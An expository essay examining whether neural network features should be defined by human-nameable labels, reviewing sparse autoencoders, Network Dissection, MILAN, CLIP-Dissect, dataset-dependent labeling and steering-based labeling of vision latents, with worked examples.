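# Defining neural network features by the concepts people can name

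## What it means to define a feature by a human label

A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes from a large set of numbers, its weights, which an automatic training process adjusts until the program does its task well. Interpretability researchers try to work out the steps the program carries out, since nobody wrote them and they can't simply be read off the weights. They usually begin by breaking the network's internal activity into pieces, and they call the pieces that matter "features". They have not settled what makes a piece a feature. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a review by about thirty researchers, reports that the field still lacks a satisfying formal definition. A common answer, more often assumed than stated, is that a piece is a feature when a person can say in words what it responds to.

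### Units, activations and labels

A network computes in layers. Each layer takes the list of numbers that the previous layer produced, computes weighted sums of them, and passes each sum through a simple function, often one that replaces negative numbers with zero. Each number on the new list is the activation of one neuron for a given input, and the neuron "fires" when that number is high. Researchers also treat the whole list as a point in an "activation space" with one dimension per neuron. A direction in this space is a fixed set of weights, one per neuron, and its activation is the weighted sum of the neurons' activations. "Unit" covers both neurons and directions. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) defines a unit as a smaller part of a network that can have a meaning of its own, and considers only units whose output is a single number.

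*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes a hypothetical neuron in a language model that takes a large positive value whenever the model is processing the word "blue" and stays close to zero otherwise. Someone who looks through enough sentences will notice the pattern and label the neuron "blue". This label describes only the inputs that activate the neuron. Before tying the neuron to the concept, Barez and colleagues also require that raising or lowering its activation push the model's output towards or away from blue things.

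Real neurons rarely respond to just one concept. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, describe one that fires on pictures of cats and also on pictures of cars. Such a neuron is polysemantic, which means that it responds to several things people regard as unrelated. Nobody would call a neuron polysemantic for firing on both spaniels and poodles, since English has the word "dog". So the usual complaint against neurons, that they are polysemantic, depends on human categories even before anyone has defined a feature.

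To explain why training would produce something like the cat-and-car neuron, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) proposed in *Toy Models of Superposition* that networks store more features than they have neurons by giving each feature its own direction, nearly at right angles to the others. A space with many dimensions has room for a huge number of such directions. They trained tiny networks to compress five made-up quantities into two dimensions and then recover them. When the quantities were usually present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the other three. When each quantity was absent 90 percent of the time, the network kept all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon. The experimenters knew what the features were because they had chosen them, but nobody has a list of the features in a network trained on real text or images.

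The most popular tool for drawing one up is the sparse autoencoder, a small second network that learns to rewrite the first network's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. If x is the list of activations in some layer, the autoencoder computes

z = g(ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)), and then x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec.

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and g keeps only the largest few entries. Training adjusts the weights W and the constants b so that x̂ comes close to x. The list z is much longer than x, but almost all its entries are zero. Each entry is one latent, with its own direction. For models that generate antibody sequences, Haque, Turnbull and colleagues made z 32 times as long as x and let 32 latents be active at a time (*Mechanistic Interpretability of Antibody Language Models Using SAEs*, 2025). Many papers call latents "features" from the start, but Sharkey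 and colleagues prefer "latent" because "feature" has come to mean several things.

### The definition and its two halves

A unit is nameable when it has a label that a person understands and that fits the unit's activations acceptably well. The nameability definition holds that a unit is a feature if, and only if, it is nameable. Written out for a unit u:

u is a feature ⇔ some label ℓ in V has fit(ℓ, u, D) ≥ τ.

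V is the vocabulary of concepts that the labeler can use and a person can understand. D is the dataset on which someone compares the label with the activations, and τ is the threshold for an acceptable score. Researchers who define features by interpretability rarely include V, D or τ in the definition, although changing any of them changes which units qualify.

The "if and only if" joins two claims that can fail separately. Sufficiency is the claim that every nameable unit is a feature. A neuron that fires on "blue" but whose output the rest of the network doesn't use is a counterexample for anyone who thinks a feature must affect what the network computes. The charge that the definition is circular, because a determined labeler can find words for nearly anything, also applies to sufficiency. Necessity is the claim that every feature is nameable, and a unit that the network relies on and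 nobody can describe would refute it. A researcher might accept that every unit with a good label is a feature and still expect the network to contain many features that have no label.

The definition also has to connect two senses of the word "feature". Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, point out that it sometimes refers to a component inside the model, such as a neuron or direction, and sometimes to a property of the input, such as a curve or the Golden Gate Bridge. Philosophers call the component the vehicle and the property its content. Under the nameability definition, a vehicle counts as a feature when a person can state its content, which is harder than it looks. Williams and colleagues ask what makes a representation stand for cats and not for cat-shaped things. On a dataset of ordinary photographs, both labels would fit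 about equally well, so a label can fit well without settling what the content is.

### Definition, evidence and aim

Papers often conflate different uses of nameability, including its use as a definition and its use as evidence. As a definition, it fixes what the word "feature" means. As evidence, it is a sign that researchers have found something that counts as a feature on other grounds. Sharkey and colleagues use it as evidence when they list the success of sparse autoencoders in finding "seemingly interpretable latents" as part of the support for the view that networks represent some concepts as directions. Evidence has to be distinct from what it supports. A rash is evidence of measles because measles is an infection and could be present without the rash. Anyone who offers good labels as evidence that an autoencoder has recovered a network's features therefore needs a separate definition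 of a feature, because if the label is the definition, anything with a good label is automatically a feature.

Making features nameable can also be the aim of the research. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, define mechanistic interpretability as studying a network's inner computations and "translating them into human-understandable algorithms". The case for this aim is fairly strong. Olah argues in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* that the space of possible inputs grows exponentially with its dimension, so nobody can understand a network by examining its behavior one input at a time. Programmers who reverse engineer a compiled program avoid the same problem by dividing its memory into variables they can understand one at a time. Olah thinks researchers must do the same with a network's activations.

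His analogy supports the aim but not the definition, because the variables in a compiled program exist before anyone names them. Such a program generally comes without variable names, and the engineer has to work out what each variable holds.

The three uses of labels lead to different conclusions when a careful search finds no good label for a unit. If having a label is what defines a feature, the unit is not one. If labels are only evidence, it may still be a feature. If naming is the aim, the researchers have more work to do. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka state the aim and then, in the same part of their article, say that features are "any interpretable properties or characteristics encoded in neurons", without giving an argument that connects the two.

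### What attracts people to it

Without some restriction, every unit would count as a feature, and so would any sum or difference of units, because each computes some function of the input. Elhage and colleagues considered defining features as arbitrary functions but were unhappy with the result, because "cat" and "car" look like features, whereas "cat+car" and "cat-car" look like mixtures of features. Olah similarly objects to a definition that puts a "car and cat detector" on a par with a car detector. Defining features by human labels makes the distinction they want, since people have a word for cats and a word for cars but no word for the two together.

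Defining features by human labels would still let in the cat-and-car neuron, because "cats or cars" is a phrase anyone understands and it fits that neuron very well. A rule against labels joined by "or" would exclude it, but ordinary words often break that rule. For example, "parent" means "mother or father". Elhage and colleagues based the distinction on the features themselves rather than on words. They treated "cat" as special because such features seem to be fundamental abstractions for reasoning about the data, and because the same ones form reliably in different models.

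Requiring names may also give researchers a point at which to stop dividing a network into smaller parts. The researcher chooses how many latents a sparse autoencoder has, and a larger number tends to split one latent into several narrower ones, an effect known as feature splitting. Williams and colleagues note that researchers lack a principled basis for choosing between the coarser and the finer result. Sharkey and colleagues observe that, at the limit, splitting produces one latent for every item in the dataset, which is less interpretable. A researcher who requires names can stop when further splitting produces latents that nobody could tell apart in words.

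Requiring that a feature have a name sets a lowest level of description but no single right one, because people have names at many levels. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) illustrates features with the word "dog", from which a model may extract "animal", "pet" and "has four legs". People can name all three, so all three qualify. Williams and colleagues doubt that there is one true decomposition, and would judge each by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention for the purpose at hand. If they are right, it is no great fault that nameability fails to pick out a unique level, but the choice of level then depends on the purpose rather than on the names.

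The strongest reason to define a feature by a human label is that people can check the label. "Blue" implies predictions about sentences the labeler never saw, and a second person can read those sentences and look at the activations. Elhage and colleagues preferred a definition that is harder to check. They defined a feature as a property of the input to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, and admitted that this was slightly circular. The essay *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* points out that their definition makes sense only to someone who accepts that such properties are real and that a large enough network would give each of them a single atom of its own. People can test whether a neuron fires on "blue" without accepting either assumption.

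### The AlphaFold objection

Elhage and colleagues came close to adopting the nameability definition. They had taken the word "feature" from units that earlier researchers could describe, such as curve detectors, dog-head detectors, and neurons for famous people, emotions and geographic regions. These were all strikingly easy to understand, so "features as interpretable properties" was an obvious candidate. They held back because of AlphaFold, a system that predicts a protein's shape from its sequence, which people cannot do unaided. If AlphaFold discovers a chemical structure that helps with the prediction, they wrote, "it very well might not be something we initially understand!" They continued with the dedicated-neuron definition in mind, but warned against committing to any definition too early.

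Olah, who co-wrote the paper, had made the same point three months earlier, in June 2022. He wrote that the easy answer is to define a feature as a meaningful property of the input that people can articulate and that the network encodes as a direction. He disliked that this answer centres on humans and excludes features they do not understand. He found it more satisfactory to define features as whatever independent units a representation can be divided into, though he granted that this definition is fuzzier.

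Elhage and colleagues use AlphaFold as a hypothetical example of a network that might contain a unit people can't describe. They did not report finding such a unit, and their argument doesn't depend on one. Research might show whether networks learn things that people have no concepts for, but defining a feature as something people can name settles the question in advance. This is an objection only to making a label necessary, and it is compatible with the idea that a unit with a good label is a feature.

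A defender of necessity can point to the word "initially". *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) separates concepts that people already understand from the wider group they could understand if given the right explanation, and expresses optimism that AI concepts belong at least to the wider group. A case that Sharkey and colleagues cite gives some support for this optimism. A small network had learned to do modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces) using a Fourier transform, a method from the mathematics of waves. Researchers had not expected this, but they recognised the method afterwards and could name it.

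The definition might instead require only that someone *could* name the unit. This version can accommodate AlphaFold, but it is close to untestable. A search can find a label but can never show that none exists, so no unit would ever count against the claim. The version that requires an actual label can be checked, but it is very likely too narrow.

Bereska and Gavves go further than Elhage and colleagues and argue outright for a definition that is not centred on humans. They define features as the fundamental units of a network's representations, which cannot be decomposed into simpler independent factors. They give two reasons for leaving people out of the definition. First, adversarial examples fool networks through changes to the input that are too slight for a person to notice. Some researchers interpret these examples as signs of features that models use but humans find meaningless,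 though Bereska and Gavves's wording leaves room for other interpretations. Second, as models surpass human abilities, what they learn may drift away from human intuition.

A definition based on irreducibility can exclude a feature such as "cat+car" without relying on anyone's vocabulary. It counts a feature as reducible if the feature is a mixture of patterns that never occur together, or if it separates into independent patterns that do occur together. This removes part of the reason for defining features by names. But it doesn't replace the person reading a list of sentences, because someone still has to establish which patterns are independent, and feature splitting suggests that the answer depends on the tool's settings.

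### The definition in recent work

Researchers still use this definition despite these objections. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* calls a feature "a human-interpretable input property". *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) defines features as "directions in activation space corresponding to interpretable concepts". Other papers use the word differently. In *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026), a feature is a pattern in the input that a particular layer encodes, with no mention of people. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) calls any unit of a sparse autoencoder a feature and leaves the relation to human concepts as a question to investigate. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists neurons, directions and the causally implicated parts of a circuit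 among the things researchers call features, and attributes this variety to genuine disagreement. Still other researchers would favour the units that give the shortest description of the network's activity.

Barez and colleagues require features to be human-interpretable in one definition but not in another. In section 4.2 of their survey, they define a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information that one can identify across different contexts, and they state explicitly that a concept need not be interpretable or have a natural human description. In section 4.3, they use "feature" to mean "any model representation corresponding to a human-interpretable concept", so a unit that tracks a machine-specific concept would represent a concept without being a feature. Their formal definition a few lines later drops this requirement. It defines a feature associated with a concept c as a geometric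 structure in activation space whose activation is predictive of c and causally relevant to it. Because section 4.2 allows machine-specific concepts, a unit that tracks one could count as a feature under the formal definition. A human label would also no longer be sufficient, because a unit with an excellent label but no causal effect would not qualify.

The requirement that features be human-interpretable may just be loose drafting. Barez and colleagues state it right after mentioning findings that models encode human-interpretable concepts as directions, and they use "feature" as a general term for what those findings describe. Elhage and colleagues started from the same kind of example but asked whether the term should cover more than such concepts. Barez and colleagues also note that most interpretability research deals with concepts people readily understand, and the definition has probably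 lasted more because of this habit than because of any argument for it.

Haque and colleagues describe features as "human-interpretable properties that are encoded by model activations" and give a rule for when a latent counts as one. For each pair of latent and concept, they computed an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of the latent's activations that fall on examples of the concept with the share of those examples on which it activates. To count, a latent had to score more than 0.2 above a trivial rule that labels every example as having the concept. If a share π of the examples have the concept, the trivial rule scores 2π/(1+π). For a concept present in a tenth of the examples, that is 0.18, so a latent needs more than 0.38. For a concept present in half of them, it needs more than 0.87. If the concept is present in two-thirds or more, no latent can pass, because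 it would need a score above 1. They call a latent that passes an "interpretable feature" when they introduce the rule and just a "feature" a few lines later.

They say that the threshold is somewhat arbitrary and that latents just below it probably still track their concept to some degree. The choice of concepts matters at least as much. They used concepts from immunology, namely which of six binding regions a part of the antibody belongs to and which inherited gene segments coded for it. Antibodies are proteins, and Elhage and colleagues also took their counterexample from protein modelling. A latent that followed some regularity immunologists have not yet described could have passed only if it happened to coincide with a concept on the list.

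## Choosing the vocabulary and dataset that supply the labels

Whoever labels a unit has to decide which words are available before looking at any activations. Haque and colleagues used a closed list, a set of concepts fixed in advance, and checked which of those concepts each latent matched. The alternative is open description, where a person or a model looks at the inputs that make the unit fire and writes whatever phrase seems to fit.

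With a closed list of concepts, two people who run the same measurement get the same label, along with a score they can compare across networks. Sometimes nothing on the list fits, and the unit gets no label. But the search can't find a concept that nobody thought to list. Open description can find concepts the researchers didn't expect, but a labeler who may write anything will almost always write something, so it takes a separate test to decide that a unit has no good label. Both methods usually need a dataset too, because the unit has to fire on something before anyone can describe what it fires on.

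### Network Dissection

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) presents a closed-list method that most later work on labeling image networks builds on or uses for comparison. Bau, Zhou and colleagues wanted to measure a network's interpretability, which they defined as "alignment with a set of human-interpretable concepts". They worked with convolutional networks, in which each unit scans the picture and produces a grid of activations, one for each location.

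The researchers first assembled the concepts by merging five existing image collections into one dataset, Broden. Annotators had already marked the contents of these images, mostly pixel by pixel. The journal version, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), reports 1,197 concepts, each corresponding to an English word. Several human decisions shaped the list. The researchers merged synonyms, ignored positions such as "left" and "top", and dropped any concept with fewer than ten sample images. A pixel that an annotator had marked "left front cat leg" was labelled "cat", "leg" and, by an automatic colour namer, "black".

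They then ran the images through the network. For each unit k they chose a threshold T_k that its activation exceeds at only 0.5 percent of all locations in the image set. They enlarged the grid of activations to the size of the picture and kept the pixels above T_k, which form the unit's mask, M_k. The pixels that annotators had marked with a concept c form the concept's mask, L_c. The score, called "intersection over union", is the area the masks share divided by the area they cover together, with both areas added up over the images:

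IoU(k, c) = Σ |M_k ∩ L_c| / Σ |M_k ∪ L_c|.

The score is 0 if the masks do not overlap and 1 if they match exactly. The unit's label is the concept with the highest score, and the unit counts as a detector for that concept if the score is above 0.04.

Suppose a unit's mask covers 10,000 pixels and the annotators marked 60,000 pixels as "dog", with 4,000 pixels in both masks. Together the masks cover 10,000 + 60,000 − 4,000 = 66,000 pixels, so the IoU is 4,000/66,000 = 0.061 and the unit counts as a dog detector. If we delete "dog" from the vocabulary, the best remaining concept is "cat", which covers 80,000 pixels and shares 2,000 with the unit's mask. The IoU is then 2,000/88,000 = 0.023, which is below the cut-off, so the unit has no label. If a unit must have a label to be a feature, this unit stopped being one because the vocabulary changed, even though the network did not.

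Bau and colleagues warned that their method works only as well as its dataset, and that a unit matching a concept absent from Broden will score badly. For them this is an ordinary limitation of measurement, because a unit that detects dogs does so whether or not the method registers it. Someone who uses the score to define features can't explain a low score this way. They could reasonably reply that the vocabulary should include every concept people have, but nobody has such a list, and without one the definition loses the repeatable score that made a closed list attractive.

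A short list can also produce a wrong label. If the unit had shared 4,000 pixels with "cat" instead of 2,000, it would have scored 4,000/86,000 = 0.047 and been labeled a cat detector. Räz (2023), in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, compares this to the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's "bad lot" argument, which is that the best hypothesis in a limited set may still be false because the set may not contain the true one.

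The cut-off is lenient, too. The unit in the example passes with a score of 0.061, although 6,000 of its 10,000 pixels lie outside dogs and it covers only a fifteenth of the dog pixels. This is a weak pass compared with the ten units from a larger network that Bau and colleagues show on the project's website as detectors of houses, dogs, trains, plants and airplanes, which score from 0.087 to 0.293. But low scores are partly a result of the method, because the mask is always small. Even if all 10,000 pixels had fallen on dogs, the score would have been only 10,000/60,000 = 0.167. For a concept that covers more than 250,000 pixels, the same unit could never score above 0.04, even if all its pixels fell on the concept.

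Bau and colleagues report that moving the cut-off changes how many units count as detectors but leaves the ranking of networks much the same. A stable ranking is enough for their purpose of comparing networks, but defining a feature requires determining which units qualify.

Bau and colleagues also checked the labels against people. They showed crowd workers the 15 most activating images for each unit of AlexNet, an early image network they had trained to recognise scenes, and asked whether a phrase described most of the highlighted patches. They counted only units for which workers had accepted a human-written label. In the last convolutional layer, workers accepted 71 percent of the Network Dissection labels, against 91 percent of the human ones. In the first layer, the figures were 37 and 82 percent. They attribute the poor first-layer result to Broden's small set of colour and texture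 labels, which lacked names that people could give these units.

The same explanation may apply to another of their findings. When they tripled the width of AlexNet's last convolutional layer to 768 units, more distinct concepts appeared, but widening it further to 1,024 and 2,048 units added few new ones. They suggest that the network had reached the limit of its capacity, or that only a limited number of concepts help with recognising scenes. It is also possible that Broden had no labels for what the extra units detected.

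### The rotation test

With 1,197 words and a lenient cut-off, a labeler might find a match for nearly anything. Bau and colleagues ran an experiment relevant to this concern. The default assumption at the time, which they trace to Szegedy and colleagues, was that individual units are no easier to interpret than random mixtures of units. If so, a name attached to a single unit would mean very little, because most other directions in the activation space would also have matched a name.

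They replaced the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of the scene-trained AlexNet with 256 random mixtures of those units. The mixing was a rotation, a change of axes that loses no information. If f(x) is the layer's output for a picture x and g is the rest of the network, the network computes g(f(x)). The rotated layer produces r = Q f(x), where Q is the rotation matrix. If the rest of the network is changed to undo the rotation first, so that it computes g′(r) = g(Qᵀr), the network gives the same answer for every picture.

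The rotated layer had detectors for 80 percent fewer distinct concepts, and the number fell gradually as the rotation increased. So not every set of units is equally nameable, at least when the labeler has a fixed list of concepts and a fixed cut-off. This counts against the charge that nameability is circular, because a labeler who could find words for any unit would have done equally well after the rotation. In a blog post called *network dissection*, Bau (2017) took the result as a hint that networks "may be rediscovering human common sense", but called it only a first step.

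The test shows that this network's neurons were a good place to look for nameable directions, but not that the network's directions must be nameable for it to work. Bau and colleagues concluded that interpretability is neither a result of a network's ability to tell pictures apart nor a precondition for it. After the rotation, the direction that was the dog neuron still exists but no longer lies along an axis, so anyone who accepts directions as units can find it again and give it the same label. Bau and colleagues also counted distinct concepts, so the 80 percent is not the share of units that lost their labels.

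Another of their comparisons, between AlexNet trained with and without batch normalization, supports the same conclusion. Batch normalization rescales each layer's activations during training. Accuracy rose slightly with it, from 50.0 to 50.5 percent, but interpretability seemed to drop considerably. They guess that the rescaling makes it easy for the axes to rotate as the network learns. If they are right, two networks could encode much the same information about scenes, but a researcher examining individual neurons would find many more features in one than in the other.

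### Opening the vocabulary

Combining the entries in a closed list gives more possible labels. Mu and Andreas did this in 2020 with logical formulas over Broden's concepts, which would allow a neuron like the cat-and-car one to be labeled "cat or car". A later version of Network Dissection replaced the human annotations with the output of a segmentation model, a network that marks which pixels show which object. Oikarinen and Weng (2022), in *CLIP-Dissect*, point out that the labels are still restricted, now to the segmentation model's own list.

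Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, gave up the list. They collected 20,000 units from seven vision networks and found the 15 images that activate each unit most. For every unit, three crowd workers looked at the highlighted regions and described what they had in common. On these 60,000 descriptions the researchers trained MILAN, a system that writes descriptions for new units. For a unit with exemplar images E, it searches for the description d that maximises

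log p(d | E) − λ log p(d), with λ = 0.2.

p(d | E) estimates how likely a person is to describe those image regions as d, and p(d) estimates how likely a person is to use d regardless of the unit. Subtracting the second term lowers the score of phrases that would fit almost any unit.

Free text can describe units that a list of nouns would miss. One unit in a scene classifier fires on patches of grass near animals but not on grass alone. Another responds to splashes of water, which have no clear equivalent in the closed lists. To compare the methods, Hernandez and colleagues withheld one network at a time from training and measured how similar in meaning each method's labels were to people's descriptions of that network's units. MILAN scored between 0.31 and 0.38 on four networks, Network Dissection between 0.21 and 0.25, and the logical formulas between 0.01 and 0.03. They attribute the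 low scores of the logical formulas to that method's smaller vocabulary and its tendency to produce complicated formulas. The comparison favours MILAN somewhat, since it had learned from descriptions of the same kind.

MILAN's vocabulary is still limited, though no list shows its limits. It comes from what crowd workers said about seven networks. MILAN describes a unit even when the unit responds to something outside that vocabulary. It labelled a unit that fires on brass instruments, among other things, "noodle dishes", and it labelled a unit that people described as "sea life" "similar color patterns". Its description of a unit that responds to dog faces and cupcakes left out the cupcakes. Because every unit gets a description, having one can't separate features from other units without a test of how well the description fits. Hernandez and colleagues call their labels partial and potentially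 noisy, and say they should complement careful review by experts.

Oikarinen and Weng wanted to avoid annotation. They used CLIP, a pair of networks that convert pictures and texts into lists of numbers so that a picture and a fitting caption get similar lists. Their vocabulary was the 20,000 most common English words. They computed how well each word matched each picture in an unlabelled set, and recorded how strongly each unit fired on the same pictures. They then labelled each unit with the word whose matches best followed its activations. This method lets researchers choose the words and pictures separately, whereas Network Dissection needs pictures that someone has annotated with the words on the list. It labelled every unit in five layers of ResNet-50, a common image classifier, in about four minutes, while Network Dissection took more than four hours.

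In an image classifier, the correct label is known only for units in the final layer, where each unit stands for a class the network was trained to recognise and should be labelled with that class's name. Oikarinen and Weng used these units to test different vocabularies on a fixed set of pictures. They measured how similar in meaning the chosen label was to the class name, with 1 being a perfect match. The average was 0.42 with Broden's concepts as the vocabulary, 0.53 with the 20,000 common words, and 0.97 with the list of class names itself. That list already contained the correct labels, and nobody can supply such a list for hidden units.

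People judged the labels from Oikarinen and Weng's method a good match for 65.5 percent of 500 randomly chosen neurons. The method works only for concepts that CLIP handles well, and they expect it to work poorly on specialised material such as astronomical images. A single word also can't fully describe a neuron that does different things at different levels of activation. Users can supply a longer list of phrases, but someone has to think of the phrases first, or coin new ones for concepts that have no word.

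A larger vocabulary can make explanations harder for people to use. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, asked 125 people to use explanations that combine several concepts. With 8 concepts to look for, participants recognised about 72 percent of those present in a picture, and with 32 they recognised about 57 percent. Most wanted no more than 32 concepts. This limit applies to explanations that show a person many concepts at once, so it doesn't rule out a large vocabulary for labeling one unit at a time.

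The same researchers studied an explanation that attributes a network's prediction of "bathroom" to the concepts toilet, shower, countertop, bathtub and screen door. They found that each of these concepts is harder for a classifier to learn than "bathroom" itself. If bathtubs are harder for a network to learn than bathrooms, it probably doesn't recognise a bathroom by first recognising the bathtub. A list of words people would use to justify a prediction may therefore be quite different from a list that describes how the network made it.

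### The same unit on different images

The dataset affects the labels even when the vocabulary is fixed and contains the correct ones. Oikarinen and Weng showed this by labeling the same final-layer units of ResNet-50 with three datasets, using the network's own class names as the vocabulary. With pictures from ImageNet, the collection on which the network was trained, they got the exact class name for 95.0 percent of the units. They got 70.5 percent with Broden's pictures and 46.2 percent with CIFAR-100, a set of tiny pictures of everyday things.

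Hidden units have no known correct labels, so researchers can only compare labels with each other. Ramaswamy and colleagues used Network Dissection to label 123 neurons of a scene classifier twice, once with ADE20k and once with Pascal, which are both parts of Broden. Sixty of the neurons got very different labels. Neuron 239 was labelled a pool-table detector with ADE20k (score 0.069) and a horse detector with Pascal (0.171). Neuron 257's label changed from "tent" to "bus". For other neurons, only the wording changed, for instance from "plant" to "potted plant".

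All of these scores are above 0.04, so neuron 239 counts as a feature on either dataset, but its label depends on which dataset is used. Ramaswamy and colleagues found that the label from one dataset usually scored below 0.04 on the other, which counts against calling such neurons polysemantic and giving them both labels. Requiring a label to pass on every dataset would leave many of these neurons with no label.

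The two collections differ in both their pictures and the concepts annotators marked, so this experiment can't separate the effect of the vocabulary from that of the images. Another of their experiments comes closer, using 32 concepts that both datasets contain. For each concept, they looked separately in each dataset for the direction in the network's activation space that best separates pictures with the concept from pictures without it. Most concepts' directions worked well within their own dataset. But the two directions for the same concept were almost unrelated, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.08, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. They suspect the mix of pictures is responsible, since dogs, for example, appear in 12 percent of Pascal pictures and 0.5 percent of ADE20k pictures. They recommend choosing images that resemble the network's training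 data and conclude that the resulting explanations hold only for images of that kind.

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues had run into the problem with text a year earlier, in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021). They fed sentences to BERT, a language model, and read the ones that most activated neuron 221 in its final layer. These sentences suggested a simple concept, but a second collection of sentences suggested a different one, and a collection of books suggested a third. Many other neurons behaved the same way. The researchers concluded that such a neuron can seem to encode one simple concept while encoding something far more complex. *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization* (2023) describes the concepts from the different datasets as entirely unrelated.

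Someone who had seen only the first collection would have had a clear label and good examples to support it. That is worse than having no label, because they could not have seen the problem from those examples. Top-activating examples are the inputs in a particular dataset that activate the feature most strongly, and a different dataset can have a different kind of input at the top.

Both studies used models that are now old, but later researchers have faced the same problem. Some have measured how much label scores change between text corpora. Others try to prevent the illusion by drawing text from several sources. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) used The Pile, a large collection of smaller text datasets, and reports that each neuron's top examples came from at least two of them. The study also examined only neurons that promote one particular next word, which should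 behave more consistently than neurons in general. It notes that the illusion could still occur if a neuron fires most strongly in only one kind of text, because the top examples would then all come from it.

### A specialist vocabulary

Protein research offers an unusually good closed list of labels. Biologists have spent decades recording what the parts of proteins do, so a researcher can compare a latent with annotations that other people made for other reasons. Simon and Zou did this in InterPLM, their 2024 study of general protein language models. Haque and colleagues adapted the procedure for antibodies. They rescale each latent's activations to run from 0 to 1, count the latent as "on" above a chosen threshold, and compare this on-off pattern with the annotations. They try five thresholds, from 0.1 to 0.9, and a latent needs to reach the required F1 score at only one of them.

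Some latents match their annotation closely. In the examples that Haque and colleagues show, a latent for the third binding region of the antibody's heavy chain fires on that region and not elsewhere, whereas the best-correlated neurons fire all along the sequence with no visible pattern. Yet a simple classifier given all the neurons identified the binding regions with 98 percent accuracy, compared with 99 percent for one given all the latents. As in the rotation test, the neurons and latents carry the same information, but individual latents are much easier to name.

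A latent that matches no entry is harder to interpret, because it will score low whether it responds to a jumble of unrelated things or to a real pattern that nobody has catalogued. The antibody study is of little help here, because the researchers tested only the 500 latents that were most useful to a classifier for predicting their chosen concepts.

A partial match may also reflect a gap in the records. Suppose a latent fires on exactly 100 stretches of protein, all of which contain a certain motif, but the database lists the motif for only 60. The other 40 count as false alarms. The share of correct activations is then 0.6, the share of listed motifs found is 1, and the F1 score is 0.75, even though the latent made no mistakes. The low score is useful to a biologist who checks whether the latent or the database is wrong about the 40 disputed stretches, but someone who treats the annotations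 as definitive has no reason to check.

Specialist labels are also meaningful only to some people. "IGHJ4", the name of a gene segment, is a good label for an immunologist but means nothing to most people. If nameability requires a label that a person understands, the definition has to specify whose vocabulary counts, or the same latent will be nameable for some people and not for others.

### Labeling by steering

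Many of the problems with datasets come from asking what a set of inputs has in common. Räz notes that people who look at the image regions themselves aren't limited to a fixed list of concepts, but that this doesn't settle whether a unit responds to airplanes or to shiny tubes with horizontal bars. He suggests combining several methods and using artificial images.

In *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026) generated labels without any example images. They trained sparse autoencoders on the vision encoders of two vision-language models, Gemma 3 and InternVL3. In these models, the encoder turns a picture into activations and passes them to a language model that can answer questions about the picture. To label a latent, they gave the encoder a plain white image, so that the latent would supply the only content. They then added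 the latent's direction to the activations at every position and asked the language model to describe the picture.

They compared this with the usual approach, where the same language model sees the five top-activating images, either with everything outside the active region masked out or with a heatmap laid over it. They also tried a hybrid that shows the images and adds the latent's direction at the same time. One score is an IoU, with the label's mask coming from a segmentation model. For another, an image generator draws pictures from the label, and the researchers measure how often such a picture activates the latent more than a random picture does. A useless label would score about 0.5 on this measure, which they call AUROC. These are the results for a middle layer of Gemma 3's encoder:

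| How the label was written | IoU | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Steering, no images | 0.211 | 0.675 |
| Top images, masked | 0.211 | 0.723 |
| Top images, heatmap | 0.198 | 0.791 |
| Hybrid, masked images | 0.216 | 0.788 |
| Hybrid, heatmap | 0.203 | 0.838 |

Steering alone does as well as the best image-based labels on overlap (IoU) but clearly worse on AUROC. The labels do depend on the latent: when Ferrando and colleagues added random directions of the same length instead, AUROC fell to about 0.44 and IoU to about 0.15. The hybrid is best on most measures, but they overstate this when they say it is best in every case. In a later layer of the same encoder, steering alone had the highest IoU. The hybrid also needs top-activating images, so it lacks the independence from a dataset that made steering attractive.

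The clearest benefit of steering is that it avoids labeling a latent by an object that merely appears alongside the one it responds to. If a latent responds to twigs, its top images will often contain birds. For one such latent, the image-based label was "Bird perched on a branch amidst blossoms", while steering produced a description of thin, intertwined branches with berries. Ferrando and colleagues examined the 300 latents on which the two methods differed most in overlap. In 125 cases, the heatmap version gave an animal label to a latent that steering had described as background. This comparison treats steering's label as correct, so it doesn't measure how often steering is wrong. The masked version made the supposed mistake in only 23 cases, which suggests that hiding the rest of the picture prevents most of these mistakes without steering.

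Steering reduces the dependence on a dataset but doesn't remove it. The latents come from an autoencoder trained on ImageNet, so a feature absent from ImageNet won't have a latent to label. The method also depends heavily on the labeler. Labels improved as Ferrando and colleagues moved from a language model with 4 billion parameters to one with 12 billion and then 27 billion. But when they showed the models the white image with no latent added, the two smaller ones correctly reported a blank, and the largest described a stylised bird in flight. A label written this way also describes what the latent causes the language model to report, which may not be what activates the latent. Haque and colleagues found that the two can differ in antibody models, where a latent that closely matched a concept did not always give control over it.

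Agreement between the methods is a useful sign, much as Räz hoped. Image-based labels that resembled the steering label for the same latent did better on nearly all the scores. For their final catalogue, Ferrando and colleagues took the best of the three labels for each latent, then discarded latents whose label scored below 0.2 on overlap or 0.3 on activation by generated images. This left about 5,000 of 7,690 latents. The steering label for one of these mentions a blurred background creating a sense of depth, and they present the latent, with some caution, as a possible depth detector. It could equally detect blur, since both labels would fit most photographs with an out-of-focus background.

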